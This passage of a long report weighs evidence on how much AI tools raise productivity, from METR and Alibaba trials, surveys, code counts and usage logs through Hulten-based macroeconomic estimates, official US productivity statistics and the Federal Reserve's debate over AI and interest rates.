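Trials are also slow compared with AI progress. Alibaba's ended in February 2024, and the paper about it is dated November 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that the well-known experiments all tested autocomplete or chat tools, not agents. Much of the workplace evidence on agents isn't randomised. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up Claude Code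 or a similar tool in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. They also already had older AI tools, so the figure doesn't compare AI with no AI.

A trial that measures only speed can miss changes in quality. At Alibaba, customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. For the agents who had the best ratings before the trial, the assistant lowered ratings and made repeat contacts more common, which the average across all agents doesn't show.

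Other drawbacks may appear only later. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with either a coding agent or a chatbot that offered only general snippets. Students with the agent were faster and more accurate, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code and did little better than the chatbot group when they had to extend it without the agent. In the study by Cruces and colleagues, by contrast, people who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it. One study tested understanding of code and the other a business case, so neither shows what happens in other kinds of work.

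Trials that compare individuals are weakest at measuring AI's effect on whole teams. If programmers with AI produce more code and colleagues in the control group have to review it, those colleagues slow down and the trial overstates the gain from AI. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, cites usage data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. Individuals kept their gains, but review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains. These data aren't from a trial, so AI may not have caused all of that growth.

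Researchers can avoid the problem by randomising whole organisations. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment on 515 startups. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all of them had credits, frontier models and training, and a randomly chosen group also learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The informed firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue. This shows the value of knowing where to use AI, but not how much the startups gained from having it. The value of knowing where to use AI may be more useful to a government choosing between subsidising AI tools and advising firms on how to use them.

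### Whether trials are still worth running

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever repeat METR's measurement, because programmers now use AI so widely. There is still a good case for trying. In the first trial, the programmers and both groups of experts were wrong about whether AI helped at all, and without the trial there would have been little reason to doubt them. Money isn't much of an obstacle, since the programmers' work in that trial came to roughly 490 hours, or about $74,000 at METR's rate, which is little compared with what can depend on the answer.

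A trial with missing tasks can also be useful for some decisions, but only if the direction of the bias is clear. If the missing tasks make the estimate too low, it is a lower bound, which can show that uplift has passed a threshold. A lower bound can't support an AI company's claim that a model is below a threshold, because that claim depends on how high uplift might be.

METR proposed six ways forward, three of which are trials:

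- **Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.** More people might agree to work without AI for a short time, and to submit all their tasks.
- **Fixed tasks.** If METR sets the tasks, nobody can withhold any. But the results then depend heavily on which tasks it picks, as with the basic web server.
- **Assigning people instead of tasks.** Each programmer would use AI for everything or for nothing. This removes some of the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects even more people to refuse to join. It would also need many more participants, since the programmers would no longer serve as their own comparison.

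The other three approaches are to observe how people use AI, ask better survey questions and test what agents can do alone. They avoid the problem of refusal by giving up the comparison that makes a trial valuable.

Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group a weaker AI tool instead of no AI, because people assigned to work without AI often break the rules and use it anyway. An AI company could do something similar whenever it has a new model by randomly choosing which staff get it first. Fewer people should refuse to take part, since nobody would have to go back to working without AI. Each trial would measure the gain over the previous model, and the results of several trials could be multiplied to estimate the gain over no AI. If each of two new models made people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, the combined multiple would be 1.69. Errors would also compound, so three estimates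 that are each 10% too high would make the total about a third too high. The first trial would still have to compare people using AI with people working without it.

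## Self-reports, output counts and usage logs

Surveys, output counts and usage logs are cheaper than trials, and researchers can use them even when nobody is willing to work without AI. But each relies on a guess about how people would work without it, and the resulting estimates of uplift are mostly too high. Survey respondents tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A raw count treats all extra output as useful, and logs cover only the work that people chose to do with AI.

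### Surveys

METR ran its survey between February and April 2026. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The median answer was 3x on speed, and between 1.4x and 2x on the three questions about value.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent put their uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. If people overstate AI's help by the same factor every year, the error cancels in the ratio between years, and value uplift grew by about half from March 2025 to March 2026. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people who now have much better tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time. In METR's first trial, which took place around early 2025, programmers believed AI was giving them a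 similar gain when it was slowing them down. The 1.3x is therefore poor evidence of the actual uplift in early 2025, though it is good evidence of what people believed then.

The sample is weak because METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. People who use AI heavily or have strong views about it may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire.

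METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may know that people overestimate AI's help and correct for it, or they may overcorrect. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to work that suits AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, the other respondents' answers are probably too high. If the employees simply do different work, we couldn't infer from the gap whether anyone else was exaggerating.

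METR also looked closely at the seven people who gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what AI could do didn't match its own experience. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

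Another check was to ask people what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which is consistent with a large gain. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it relied on Claude to estimate the salaries. Employees also have little reason to pay for a tool that mostly benefits their employer.

### Recall, framing and imagining work without AI

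In Anthropic's August 2025 survey of 132 employees, staff reported an average productivity gain of 50%, up from the 20% they recalled for a year earlier. Anthropic also saw merged pull requests per engineer rise 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, and says this roughly corroborates the survey answers. But staff already had some AI before that rise, so it should be compared with the change in their reported gain. Going from a 20% gain to a 50% gain means getting only 25% more done (1.5/1.2). If the periods are comparable, pull requests grew much faster than people thought their productivity did.

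The first question on Anthropic's questionnaire asked for the respondent's name, so employees were not anonymous when they told their employer how useful its main product was. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have inflated the answers. It recruited about half of the respondents through posts on internal Slack channels. The rest came from the 207 people it messaged directly, of whom 31% replied.

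The productivity question had one option for getting less done, one for no significant change and six for getting more done. Someone who had lost 5% of their output would have ticked the same box as someone who had lost half of it. The question also didn't measure how far gains exceeded 100%, because its highest option was "more than 100%". If the 14% of respondents who chose that option had all quadrupled their output, counting them as having doubled it would lower the average gain by 28 percentage points.

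Agree-or-disagree questions have a similar problem. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, warns that positively worded questions can make bad outcomes look neutral. If AI has slowed one programmer down and had no effect on another, both can only disagree with "AI makes me more productive".

Survey questions about satisfaction don't measure time saved. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot. Most (86%) were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Saving less than an hour in a 40-hour week is equivalent to a speed multiple below 1.03. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving only half an hour a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

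Better wording can't fully solve the problem that respondents have to imagine working without AI. METR's respondents had used AI for programming for an average of 19 months. They had to estimate how long tasks would take without it, when they might not have done those tasks by hand for a year or more, and which of the tasks they would have done at all. Anthropic admits that many of the staff who gave the 4x figure in March 2026 may not have thought carefully about such subtleties.

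It is hard to tell how much surveys overstate productivity gains. *Vibe Coding* finds a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest estimates, which come from self-reports and vendors, and the lowest, which come from independent measurement. But METR points out that most of the relevant experiments tested AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the gap may therefore come from improvements in AI.

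### Output counts

Output counts don't rely on people's memory, but the result depends on which output is counted. *Vibe Coding* cites 2025 data on about 10,000 programmers in which completed tasks rose by 21% and pull requests by 98%. A company could report either number as its productivity gain.

Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. According to Kwa, code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times that level in the next two quarters. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged by May 2026.

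Kwa argues that the eightfold rise probably means that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. The 2.83x from the earlier calculation is 8 raised to the power of one half, the assumed share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. It hardly depends on $\sigma$, the ease of substituting code for other work. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ the coding share, then near $\sigma = 1$ the uplift $U$ changes by approximately

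$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when $M = e^2$, or about 7.4. At $M = 8$ it is only 0.08, so raising $\sigma$ by one changes the uplift by about 2%. The change is this small because 8 happens to be close to $e^2$. If the true increase in useful code is 4.4-fold, the same change in $\sigma$ lowers the uplift by about 10%.

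The argument's other premises matter more:

- **AI caused the rise.** Four flat years followed by a steep climb make this fairly convincing, although staff, projects and computing power changed too.
- **Coding took up half of researchers' time.** Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the uplift falls below 2x if the true share was less than a third.
- **New code is no wordier than old code.** In METR's first trial, the ten programmers who did tasks of both kinds wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI, which is where Kwa's figure of 1.83 comes from. Kwa also argues that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when the count stood at 2.5 times the old level, and newer models don't seem much wordier. But people who no longer have time to read their code may let it bloat.
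- **A line of code is worth as much as before.** Many Anthropic staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. That addresses quality but not whether anyone needed the code.
- **Researchers spend their time where it is most valuable.** If they write extra code because it is fun or easy, the count overstates their uplift. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI improves.
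- **The average describes everyone.** Kwa treats the 8x as a mean, which a few very heavy users could raise. Anthropic also counts anyone who has contributed code in the past year, so a change in who contributes would shift the figure.
- **AI doesn't help with anything except coding.** This is almost certainly false, and correcting it would raise the estimate.

The table applies the basic formula with one change at a time.

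| Change to Kwa's assumptions | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.83x |
| Coding took 30% of researchers' time | 1.87x |
| New code is 1.83 times as wordy | 2.09x |
| New code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value | 1.63x |
| Half of contributors merge 15 times as much code, and half merge no more than before | 2.44x |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22x |

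The fourth row is based on an objection from Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR. Rush finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa, whose central estimate is about 2.5x, puts too much weight on a single metric. The conclusion that uplift exceeds 2x holds under most single changes, but moderate errors in two premises would overturn it. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to rule out such errors.

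### A company that set out to double its output

A count is more informative with a comparison group. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used the company's main AI tools.

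One way to estimate uplift from output counts is to compare each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, then divide out the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25x. This method assumes that the developer's output would have grown at the same rate as the colleagues' output if the developer had not adopted AI.

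The company reached its target in the tenth month by the simplest measure, pull requests per active developer. These rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09x. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and the gain grew with use to 1.46x by April 2026. Much of the remaining rise occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models or AI code reviewers could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI. He et al. therefore estimate AI's effect at between about 1.5x and 2.09x.

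Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and more productive developers may use it more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 1.14x and 1.18x, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, although He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Only 36 developers worked without AI after the last model release in the study, so this method, like trials, is running short of developers to compare AI users with.

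He and colleagues found no sign that developers split their work into smaller pull requests, as they might if they knew their employer was counting them. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Lines of code rose more than pull requests, about 2.2x against 1.8x on one comparison, so a company that counted lines would have reported a larger gain.

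Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The number of pull requests across the company more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. By the end, humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

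The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, since it had no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. He and colleagues advise treating their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Review also limits gains at other companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used a similar method on data from 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, this was because review slowed and more code needed revision. Output counts taken before review will therefore tend to overstate a firm's gains.

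### Usage logs

Researchers can use logs to estimate time saved. For example, Amy Deng analyzed Claude Code transcripts from January 2026, covering 5,305 coding sessions by seven METR staff. For each person and day, Deng divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time spent with it.

To measure the time spent with AI, Deng split the day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running. One language model condensed the transcripts, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful results. Deng told the second model to ignore failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. If someone typed messages in six windows (one hour) while three agents did jobs that would take the engineer one, two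 and three hours, the saving would be six hours divided by one, or 6x.

Deng treats the result, an average saving of about 1.5x to 13x depending on the person, as a soft upper bound, partly because the transcripts leave out everything people did without AI, which is presumably where AI helps least. Specialists are also faster at their own work than the generic engineer assumed in the model's estimates.

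Estimates of time saved can also overstate uplift because some of the work would never have happened without AI. When one staff member went through eight of their pull requests, this was true of about three and a half, which made up 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, a saving of 10x would fall to 5.3x.

The time estimates also seem too long. Deng compared the model's estimates with 34 made by people. They usually agreed within a factor of two or three, but the model's were longer in most cases. When several staff estimated their own time savings on particular days, every answer was below the figure from the logs. The ten-minute windows may add to the overestimate, because someone who reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing appears to have spent no time on it. The bound is only soft because people might gain even more from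 AI outside Claude Code, though Deng doubts that these seven did.

Logs can capture parallel work, which METR's trials measured badly. The person with the largest time saving averaged 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running more agents may really have made that person more productive, or encouraged less valuable work.

Deng adapted the method from Anthropic, which had Claude estimate time savings in 100,000 conversations. The 80% saving in Tamkin and McCrory's estimate comes from that work, which covered tasks that would have taken people about 1.4 hours on average without AI. The same caution applies, since a conversation doesn't show how long the user later spent checking or correcting the answer.

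Estimates of this kind are probably better at showing trends than levels. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had three language models estimate how long an engineer would have taken to write by hand the code that 41 core contributors added to OpenAI's public Codex project. The models ranked the changes by size in largely the same order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The share of the contributors' working days that produced code estimated to need more than 24 hours by hand rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. A constant error can't easily explain that growth, but a shift towards work that AI does quickly could.

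### The estimates on a common scale

Taken at face value, these figures range from almost no gain to 13x. They are easier to compare when converted to value uplift for the researcher in the earlier example, who spent half the day coding before AI and whose output follows the square-root rule. That researcher's value uplift is the square root of either the coding speed-up or the increase in code. If a survey answer of $S$ is a speed-up on the work people do now, value uplift is $\sqrt{2S-1}$.

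The table also includes METR's second trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) say the trial probably understates the speed-up.

| Source | Original figure | Value uplift in the example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, from August 2025 | 1.04x and 1.22x speed on coding tasks | 1.0x to 1.1x | Too low |
| Anthropic's survey, August 2025 | 1.5x as much done | 1.4x | Probably too high |
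| METR's logs, January 2026 | 1.5x to 13x speed on AI-assisted work | 1.2x to 3.6x | Too high |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 3x speed | 2.2x | Probably too high |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4x output | 2.6x | Probably too high |
| He and colleagues, April 2026 | 1.46x to 2.09x pull requests | 1.2x to 1.4x | Unclear |
| Anthropic's code count, second quarter of 2026 | 8x lines | 2.8x, or 2.1x if code is 1.83 times as wordy | Probably too high |

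Much of the disagreement disappears after the conversion, which suggests that it came from measuring different things. METR's survey is a useful check because it asked the same people about both speed and value. Their 3x answer on speed converts to 2.2x, and they put their value uplift at 1.4x to 2x when asked directly. The conversion is still rough because it assumes that everyone used to spend half their time coding, and the estimates cover different people and models. All the estimates predate the models released in the second half of 2026.

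The largest remaining gap is between Anthropic and the company that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic's better models may explain a good part of it. By April 2026, the company in the study had roughly doubled its pull requests using publicly available models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's output in lines of code was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when Kwa thinks its staff already had Opus 4.6, and the big jump came after they got Mythos Preview. The two companies may therefore have had fairly similar gains from similar models, although pull requests and lines of code are different measures.

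Anthropic says its code count fits its employees' impressions of large gains, but the two aren't independent. Engineers can see how much code they are merging and may base their answers on it. If they do, both figures would be too high for the same reason. Different methods can also give very different results within one organisation. METR's staff had savings of up to 13x according to their logs, but they reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. Similarly, Kwa and Rush disagree about Anthropic because nobody has measured how much of the extra code is worth having. Anthropic could narrow that disagreement by comparing the length and usefulness of samples of its old and new code.

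## From time saved on tasks to economic growth

Economists measure productivity in two main ways, and estimates of AI's effect on a whole economy use both. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when people work more effectively, but also when they get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that extra hours and extra capital don't explain. Suppose an economy's output grows by 3% in a year, hours don't change, and its stock of buildings, machines and software grows by 5%. If 40% of income goes to owners of capital, the extra capital accounts for 0.4 × 5%, or 2 percentage points of the growth. Labour productivity has risen by 3% but TFP by only 1%.

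The same AI gain is larger when measured as labour productivity than as total factor productivity (TFP), because firms that find AI useful also invest more, which raises labour productivity but not TFP. Anthropic's first national estimate was 1.8 percentage points a year for labour productivity and 1.1 for TFP.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Most estimates get from tasks to the economy with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small changes, the economy-wide gain in TFP is roughly the cost saving on each task, weighted by that task's share of the economy:

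$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i c_i$$

Here $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of total spending and $c_i$ is the proportional fall in its cost. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources. This figure doesn't depend on where the freed resources go, because in an efficient economy a little extra labour or capital is worth about the same wherever it is used.

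The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, applied the theorem to AI. Acemoglu's inputs were that AI would affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4% on average:

$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

That is a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Both inputs came from evidence available in 2024, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. Later estimates use the same method, though, with different inputs.

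### Anthropic's estimates

Anthropic used the 100,000 Claude conversations described earlier. Claude estimated an average time saving of 80%, which would cut a typical 90-minute task to 18 minutes. Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and had Claude estimate how much of a worker's time each task takes. Anthropic weighted occupations by their total wages and assumed no gain on any task that didn't appear in the conversations.

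Anthropic compared Claude's time estimates for 1,000 software tasks with the recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This is a respectable result given that Claude saw only a title and a description. But the comparison tested only estimates of the time needed without AI, and only in software. Estimates of the time needed with AI matter just as much, and Anthropic had no real-world data to check them.

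The sum uses the natural logarithm of the speed multiple. For small savings this is almost the same as the percentage saved, but an 80% saving makes a task five times as fast, which counts as ln 5, or 1.61. The estimate covers roughly 11% of work (by wages), so the total is 0.11 × 1.61, or about 0.18, which is 1.8 percentage points a year over ten years.

This is a TFP gain of about 11% over the decade, roughly sixteen times Acemoglu's figure. The larger share of tasks accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the much larger saving on each task accounts for the remaining factor of nearly seven. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much AI helps when people use it.

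*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) revised the estimate in January, using a million conversations from Claude.ai, the chat product, and a million records from the API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. It also made two adjustments. The first multiplies the gain on each task by Claude's success rate. The second accounts for slow tasks holding back the rest of a job, using the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, from the earlier example of a researcher's day.

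| Assumptions | Claude.ai, points a year | API, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original method ($\sigma = 1$) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottlenecks ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers shift easily to sped-up tasks ($\sigma = 1.5$) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The first row doesn't confirm the original result, although its sample is ten times as large. Appel and colleagues had to decide how to treat tasks that appear very rarely, and they chose a cut-off of 200 conversations in a million because it reproduced the 1.8. Including every task seen at least 15 times would have given about five points a year. They call that increase mechanical, since it comes from assuming that a handful of conversations about a task means AI could speed up that task throughout the economy. But the 1.8 relies on the same assumption, with a stricter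 cut-off.

### Adoption, checking and the use of saved time

Both Anthropic estimates assume that everyone in the US will use AI for these tasks within ten years. They also assume that AI will not improve in that time, which Anthropic considers unlikely.

The working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic Institute, 2026) treats adoption as a separate input. It estimates that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of the economy's work, but people used it for only about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The one-tenth figure is a judgement. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but firms that use it still do most of their work without it.

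They also use a much smaller gain per task. Their starting values, based on field trials and leading firms, are 0.30 to 0.45 in logs, about a quarter of the 1.61 from Claude conversations. With these values, the original 1.8 points would fall to between 0.3 and 0.5, even with universal adoption. (Peter McCrory is an author of all three Anthropic studies.)

Time spent checking and correcting AI's work, which the conversations don't show, could explain a good part of that difference. If the typical 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and then 15 minutes of checking, its speed multiple falls from 5 to 2.7. If that were true of every task, the 1.8 would fall to about 1.1. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) that it could not see Claude's impact outside user sessions, and it has since begun surveying users.

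The January adjustment for failed tasks may also be too generous. Multiplying the gain by the success rate assumes that failed attempts waste no time. If Claude fails at a third of tasks, and the user notices only after 18 minutes and then has to do the whole task by hand, the redone work adds an average of 30 minutes per task. The average task then takes 18 + 30 = 48 minutes, a multiple of 1.9, and the 1.8 points fall to 0.7 instead of 1.2. That is close to a worst case, since people can often salvage part of a failed attempt. Appel and colleagues suggest a more favorable interpretation, in which workers know which parts of a task AI can do and use it only for those.

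Even a genuine time saving raises output only if people use the time productively. If an accountant finishes her work at three but stays at the office until five, the saving doesn't appear in output per hour. AI may also free so much labour that people lose their jobs and take months to find new ones. Korinek and colleagues include this kind of unemployment in their model. In their most extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, but it would be 37% higher if the wages of office and professional workers adjusted immediately and kept unemployment low.

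### When the gains are large

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes, and making a task five times as fast isn't small. The formula used earlier for the researcher's day shows how much this matters. Suppose AI speeds up 11% of all work. If that work becomes 5% faster, output per hour rises by about 0.5% whatever the value of $\sigma$. If it becomes five times as fast, output per hour rises by 10% when $\sigma$ is 0, 13% when it is 0.5, 19% when it is 1 and 44% when it is 2.

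This is because each task's share of the economy changes as AI speeds up some tasks. When people can't easily substitute one task for another, they spend less on the faster tasks and more on the slow ones, so further gains on the faster tasks matter less. For example, a teacher who plans lessons in minutes still has to spend the same hours in the classroom. When substitution is easy, people do more of the faster tasks and their share grows, so the theorem understates the gain by holding shares fixed.

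Estimates of $\sigma$ for the economy range from below 1 to above 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, so in their model the simple sum is slightly too high. In their middle scenario, by 2030 AI does 12% of the work with a log gain of 0.45 on each task, and labour's share of income is 60%. The theorem gives 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032, while the exact solution is 0.029.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of work done with AI | Cost saving on that work | TFP gain | GDP gain |
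|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 26% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 12% | 36% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| Extreme | 30% | 55% | 13.4% | 32.4% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because AI also attracts investment, so a TFP estimate used as a forecast of output growth will be too low. But if the supply of capital for that investment responds only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32% to 21%.

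New goods are harder to include because the calculation starts from a list of tasks that people already do. It can capture the value of a cheaper version of an existing service, but not of a service that nobody offered before. It also doesn't predict how firms will reorganise. Anthropic points out that electricity and computing transformed productivity more by leading firms to reorganise production than by speeding up old tasks.

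Faster invention could matter most, since a discovery can raise productivity throughout the economy. Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect by 2030, largely because they assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP with or without AI, so AI helps research only by making the economy richer. If GDP is 5% higher, research spending is 5% higher, and annual TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. The extra research would eventually make it about 10% larger, but that would take decades.

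This leaves out some of the ways better research could lead to more automation and then to still better research. Korinek and colleagues accept that their innovation effect is probably a lower bound. It would certainly be too low if AI helped researchers much more than it helped the average worker.

Simply adding up the time saved on tasks can therefore overestimate growth over the next few years and underestimate it in the long run. In the near term, the main errors are assuming that people already use AI widely and ignoring the time they spend checking its output. Over a longer period, those errors should shrink, while the investment, new goods and inventions left out of the sum should matter more.

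### Official statistics and the 2026 scenarios

Official figures avoid all these assumptions because they measure the economy's actual output and hours worked. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US labour productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, and by 2.4% over the full year. It has grown an average of 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

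It is tempting to credit AI with the improvement on the previous cycle. But most of the period since 2019 came before AI was in wide use, and growth over the past year was barely above the average for that period. If AI had already been adding 1.8 points a year, growth without it would have been only 0.6%, far below the previous cycle's rate. An effect of 1.0 point would leave 1.4%, which is quite plausible. So the statistics are evidence against the larger effect having arrived already, but they can't rule out the smaller one. (Anthropic's figures are averages for a decade and do not predict growth in 2026.)

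Korinek and colleagues' inputs imply a smaller effect so far. With AI doing 1.4% of all work, Hulten's theorem gives a cumulative TFP gain of about 0.25% to 0.4% since 2024. If labour productivity has risen two to three times as much as TFP, as GDP does in their scenarios, AI has added roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth.

An effect of that size is very hard to detect in the official data. The preliminary figure for growth over the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was 0.3 points below the revised one. The revision to the quarterly rate was larger, from 3.6% to 4.9%. Growth also varies widely by sector. Over the same year, productivity rose 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell 0.1% in manufacturing, so it would be easy to find a figure to support almost any view of AI.

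Korinek and colleagues do not say which of their scenarios is most likely. They place Acemoglu's estimate near the modest scenario and a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast of about 1.5 points a year near the substantial one. When they surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI and put the answers into the model, the median GDP gain for 2030 was 8.6%, also near the substantial scenario. This result is weak evidence about what will happen because it reflects public expectations, especially since only 3,259 people answered all the questions needed. Some economists, including Ben Moll, doubt that growth will reach the more dramatic levels, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

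Current statistics can't settle this disagreement, because the three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026 and barely differ before the end of 2027. By 2030, GDP would be growing at 2.4% a year in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one. Until then, the share of work done with AI and the time saved on each task, after subtracting time spent checking the output, are likely to be more informative than national productivity figures.

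## Economic decisions that cite AI productivity

AI productivity is now cited in debates about US interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raises rates to slow spending when inflation is too high and lowers them when the economy needs support. Kevin Warsh, its chairman since May 2026, has argued that AI could let it keep rates lower. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, quotes a newspaper column that predicted AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". The column was published in November 2025, shortly before Warsh was picked for the job.

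### The case for lower rates

The argument is that AI raises productivity growth, so the economy's capacity to supply goods and services grows faster than demand for them. Inflation then eases, and the Fed can set lower interest rates than it otherwise would. Hardly anyone disputes the basic economics, which *My Warsh decoder ring* calls "Econ 101". People disagree about how large the gain will be, when it will arrive and what else AI will do to the economy in the meantime.

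Warsh's case for faster productivity growth rests mostly on what AI might do. In November 2026, Warsh said that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth well above its long-run average, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Recent productivity figures are good, but they are weak evidence for this claim because, according to a summary by the financial news service Newsquawk, Warsh has acknowledged that the strong growth predates the gains from AI adoption. A lasting change is also hard to recognise while it is happening, which *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the president of the New York Fed, describes as one of the most fundamental challenges that policymakers face.

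Warsh has become more careful on this point since the 2025 column. At the Senate confirmation hearing, Warsh said the Fed needed better data and should resist betting on gains that might not materialise, Asianet Newsable reported. In an August speech to central bankers at Jackson Hole, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) left open whether, and when, AI would cause a significant, sustained rise in productivity.

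The most immediate objection is to the next step, that supply will outpace demand. Companies have to build data centres before anyone can use the AI that runs in them, so the spending comes before any gain in supply. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that business investment in equipment and intangibles had grown by around 9% over the year, and AI construction probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said in November that the construction was pushing up demand and inflation, and that any relief from productivity would come only "in the future". *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) notes that he gave no timeline.

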